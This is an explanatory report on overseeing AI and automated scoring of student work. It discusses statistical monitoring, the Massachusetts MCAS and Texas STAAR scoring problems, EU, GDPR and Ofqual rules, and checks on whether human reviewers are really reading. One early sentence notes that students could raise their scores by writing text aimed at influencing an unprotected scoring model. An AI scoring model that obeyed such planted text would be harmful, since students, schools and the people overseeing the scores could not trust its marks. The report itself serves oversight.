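The second and third steps find different problems. The weekly set reveals changes in the software, and it costs little because it needs no new human scoring. Suppose repeated runs normally disagree on 3% of labels. A set of 200 answers would then show about six changes a week, and chance alone would produce 15 or more only about once in a thousand weeks. But these 200 answers can't reveal a change in the students. If a new textbook teaches them to explain anaemia in words that the model misreads, only newly written answers will show it.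 Students can also raise their scores by writing text meant to influence the model, if the system has no protection against it.

Records matter most when something has gone wrong. A school that discovers in March that its January prompt wrongly gave credit for "tired" can find and rescore the affected answers only if it recorded which prompt scored each answer.

### How many answers to rescore

Suppose a school rescores 400 answers and the model's label is right on 372 of them, or 93%. The usual 95% margin of error is

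1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 400) = 0.025

so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 90.5% to 95.5%. If the next sample of 400 gives 91%, the school can't tell whether the model has got worse or the sample was unlucky. The table shows how likely two such samples are to reveal a real decline, using the conventional 5% significance test.

| True accuracy falls from 93% to | Chance that two samples of 400 reveal it | Answers needed in each sample for an 80% chance |
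|---|---|---|
| 91% | 18% | about 2,900 |
| 88% | 68% | about 540 |
| 83% | 99% | about 160 |

At half a minute per answer, a person needs a little over three hours to score 400 short answers and about 24 hours to score 2,900. Few schools will spend 24 hours every month to catch a fall of two points. They can instead combine monthly samples of 400. Nine of these give a margin of about 0.8 points, though by then a slow decline may have affected most of a year's work.

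Breaking the results down by question or group makes the margins wider. If the 400 answers are spread evenly over ten questions, each question has 40 answers and a margin of about eight points. Samples this small can still reveal a question or group on which the model does very badly.

Testing a new model version takes less work, because both versions can score the same answers. Suppose the old and new versions give different yes/no labels to 24 of 400 answers. People need to judge only those 24 to find out which version is more accurate. If the old version is right on 18 of them and the new one on six, accuracy has fallen by three percentage points. If the two were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The same fall between two separate samples of 400 could easily be due to chance.

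### The Massachusetts essays

A good average can hide a rare but serious fault. In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state's MCAS tests didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found that one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

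The state education department blamed a temporary technical problem with its automated scoring for about 1,400 wrongly scored essays out of 750,000, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the state said the problem was over by early August. The department also said the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That average can't be right if 1,400 essays were wrong, because that would be nearly ten essays per district. Perhaps most districts had one or two and a few had many more.

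People were already checking some of the computer's scores. Under the state's rules, set out in DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, the computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained scorers check 10% of them. If they had checked a random 10% of all 750,000 essays, they would have read about 140 of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays. But 140 errors among 75,000 checked essays would lower the agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

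Checking agreement by batch is more likely to catch a temporary fault. If all 1,400 errors fell in one batch of 5,000 essays, 28% of that batch would be wrong, and even the usual 10% check would show it clearly. Someone should also look at each large gap between machine and human scores, even when average agreement is good. A simpler safeguard is to have a person read every full-length essay that gets a zero.

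Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would help, but even a 25% check would leave three-quarters of students without a human reader. The fault was discovered because Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems, and because a teacher who knew the students' work read the essays.

### Rescoring in Texas

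Texas began using an automated engine to score the open-ended questions in its STAAR tests in December 2023, with people reviewing about a quarter of the results. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), a Texas Tribune story, reports that requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. People did all the rescoring. In 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores, twice as many as the year before. The engine had originally given 58% of the raised scores, and people had given the rest.

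The state was already using the engine when it received only 2,758 requests, so the switch to machine scoring can't by itself explain the rise. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes it to superintendents learning that they could ask, both from each other and from the news. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, takes it as a sign that teachers who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Both explanations could be true.

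The engine had drawn criticism from the start because many students got zeros in the first round of computer-scored tests. The agency pointed out that many of them were retaking the exam. It also told NBC DFW that the new rubric gives an off-topic answer zero even if the grammar is perfect, while the old one gave some credit for any attempt. When an agency changes the rubric and the scorer at about the same time, outsiders can't easily tell which caused a change in scores. Having people rescore a random sample of the zeros under the new rubric would have helped separate the two effects.

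The agency's spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, defended the engine by saying that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, so the saving is about $5 or $6 per student.

State officials also stress that the engine isn't generative AI like ChatGPT, because it doesn't "learn" from one response to the next. Prompted language models don't either. The engine differs from them because it was trained on thousands of human-scored answers, so the Texas figures are weak evidence of how accurately GPT or Claude would score the same answers.

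### Why the Texas figures are not error rates

Of the 64,489 requests, 13,300 (21%) raised a score. This doesn't mean that 21% of all scores were wrong, because schools chose which answers to submit. An unsuccessful request costs $50, so they had good reason to pick answers that looked underscored. The share varies with what schools submit. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that in 2025, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted statewide, compared with about a third of the tests Dallas submitted across all grades.

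A higher score on rescoring doesn't prove that the first score was a mistake, either. In spring 2024, two human raters in Texas gave the same score to 68% to 84% of the answers to two-point reading questions. If half of the disagreements go in each direction, a second reader would raise the scores of 8% to 16% of randomly chosen answers.

The agency says rescoring changed less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers, according to a summary of the Tribune story, Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Like the 21%, this figure isn't an error rate. The number of requests was only about 2% of the number of students tested, and a wrong score can't be counted as a change if nobody rescored the answer.

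The 58% shows even less about whether the engine scores worse than people do. Comparing them requires knowing how many of the submitted scores originally came from the engine and how many from people. The table shows how the answer changes under different assumptions.

| Machine's share of the submitted scores | Machine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
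| 50% | 24% | 17% |

If the engine scored about three-quarters of the challenged answers, as it did of all answers, schools' challenges to human scores succeeded more than twice as often as their challenges to the engine's. Even so, the engine might not be more accurate, because schools may have been quicker to challenge machine scores and people may have scored the harder answers. In a fair comparison, experts would blindly rescore a random sample of answers that both the engine and people had scored.

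A separate review that year found more underscored students than the appeals did. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), another Tribune story, reports that about 27,200 students gained credit on questions that ask for a number, word or short phrase. The automated engine had not scored any of those answers. Experts looked for answers that deserved credit but didn't fit the original scoring rules, and Kobersky gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". The review covered more than 1.6 million exams, whether or not anyone had complained, and raised the scores of 1.7% of them.

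### Making appeals fair

Appeals can be unequal even when the rescoring is careful. In Texas in 2026, a student's chance of a higher score depended partly on what the district could afford and what it stood to gain. More than 250 districts and charter networks requested rescoring, and nearly 90% of them had at least one score go up. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34% of them received higher scores. At $50 for each test whose score didn't go up, the district would have paid about $170,000, or roughly $100 per raised score. North East, another large district, submitted none because it concluded that requests wouldn't help its scores or campus ratings.

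Texas has made part of the process automatic. A state law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore certain reading and language arts tests from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced that rescoring would start earlier, with the December 2025 high-school tests. If a student is one point below the next performance level, a person rescores the essay without anyone having to ask or pay. One district told the Tribune that it then used its own rescoring requests for students two points away.

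The automatic rule uses human readers where a single point matters most, but only for students just below the line. Suppose 1,000 students fall one point short and second readers raise 10% of them, simply because readers differ. A hundred students move up a level, while students who landed just above the line through a lucky first score keep their places. Giving students the benefit of the doubt is reasonable, but it means that pass rates from before and after the change aren't quite comparable.

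A school's own appeals process can be simpler. Students should know that a model scored their work, which rubric it used, how long they have to object, and whether the score can go down. If a student objects, a person who hasn't seen the original score should mark the answer. Making the first challenge free avoids the inequality in Texas. If there are too many challenges to handle, the scoring probably needs attention.

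The school should record successful challenges by question and check whether the same mistake affected students who didn't complain. In Texas in 2025, rescoring raised third-grade test scores so often that Stephanie Elizalde, the superintendent in Dallas, asked, "What happened in third grade?" Rescoring a random sample of third-grade answers from across the state could have shown whether the problem went beyond the tests that schools had chosen to challenge.

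### European Union law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, as Karjus and colleagues note in their study of Estonian exam essays. The category includes systems that use those outcomes to steer a student's learning, so it can cover a platform that chooses exercises as well as a system that scores exams. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, and one of its examples is software that checks a teacher's finished grades for inconsistencies.

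These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes education. Systems already on the market or in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, which might include replacing the underlying language model. However, systems intended for public authorities, which would normally include a state exam body, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

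The amendment also affects the fourth monitoring step. Checking errors by ethnicity or disability requires data that EU law specially protects. The original Act gave only the providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect bias. The amended version extends that basis to organisations that use the systems, such as schools, but only in exceptional cases, when using the data is strictly necessary and strict safeguards are in place.

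EU data-protection law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision. The regulation's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

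Failing a school-leaving exam very probably has such an effect, while a hint on a practice question does not. Cases in between, such as placement in a lower maths group, are debatable.

A school can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a teacher click "approve". In a 2023 case about credit ratings, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a model's mark that teachers almost never change.

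### England and the American states

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, is stricter about the qualifications it oversees. In its policy on AI, Ofqual (2024) says that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, partly because marking decisions require human judgment. It also cites the risk of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. AI may complement human marking or check its quality. Computer marking that follows a fixed scheme set by experts doesn't count as AI under the policy.

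The ban follows from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* by the exam body Gateway Qualifications. Gateway says the ban also applies when a school or college marks work towards a Gateway qualification. The ban doesn't prevent a teacher from using a model to comment on ordinary classwork.

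Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026 with more emphasis on innovation and growth. But its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says that "our regulatory approach remains the same". Exam bodies in England therefore still can't let a model award marks by itself, however well it performs in tests.

The US states of Texas and Massachusetts each set their own minimum for human scoring. In grade 10, Massachusetts goes beyond its 10% check by having both a person and the computer score every essay. People also score all the shorter written answers on the state's English tests.

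### What human oversight requires in practice

All these rules call for human involvement, but they ask people to do very different things:

| Rule | What people have to do | Does a person judge every student's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| England, regulated qualifications | Use their own judgment in marking decisions | Yes |
| Massachusetts essays, grade 10 | Give a score alongside the machine's | Yes |
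| Massachusetts essays, grades 3–8 | Check 10% | No |
| Texas open-ended answers | Score at least 25%, and rescore essays one point below a performance level | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Understand the system's limits, and be able to override or stop it | The Act doesn't say so directly |

Checking a sample of essays helps people oversee the scoring system, because it can show that the engine is too harsh or has stopped working properly. It doesn't help a student whose essay falls outside the sample. The student in Lowell who got a zero needed someone to read that particular essay. Karjus and colleagues conclude that the AI Act rules out fully automated grading of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control, and that trained assessors must remain responsible for the final scores. That is their interpretation, and regulators and courts haven't yet had to apply the high-risk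 rules to an exam.

Meaningful control takes time. Estonia's twelfth-grade essays should be about 400 words long, and reading one takes around 100 seconds at an ordinary pace. Someone who approves 300 scores an hour has 12 seconds for each, so they can't be reading the essays. Reading all 7,672 essays from 2024 once would take about 213 hours, or a little over five working days for a team of five, which is feasible for a small country's final exam. In Texas, even one minute on each of 3.2 million reading tests would take more than 53,000 hours, so a large testing programme has to decide which scores people will check.

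Reviewers also need the authority to change a score without justifying it to a manager who wants the results out. They need the rubric, the whole answer and a record of the model's known weaknesses. The AI Act requires that they be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Greek teachers' acceptance of wrong scores suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

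A school can test whether reviewers are paying attention by adding 40 answers with deliberately wrong scores to a batch of 1,000 and removing them before results go out. If reviewers correct 36 of the 40, they are reading the answers, but if they correct only eight, their approval provides very little oversight. The share of scores they change in normal use can't show this, because a rate of 1% could mean either that the model is excellent or that reviewers are approving scores without checking them.
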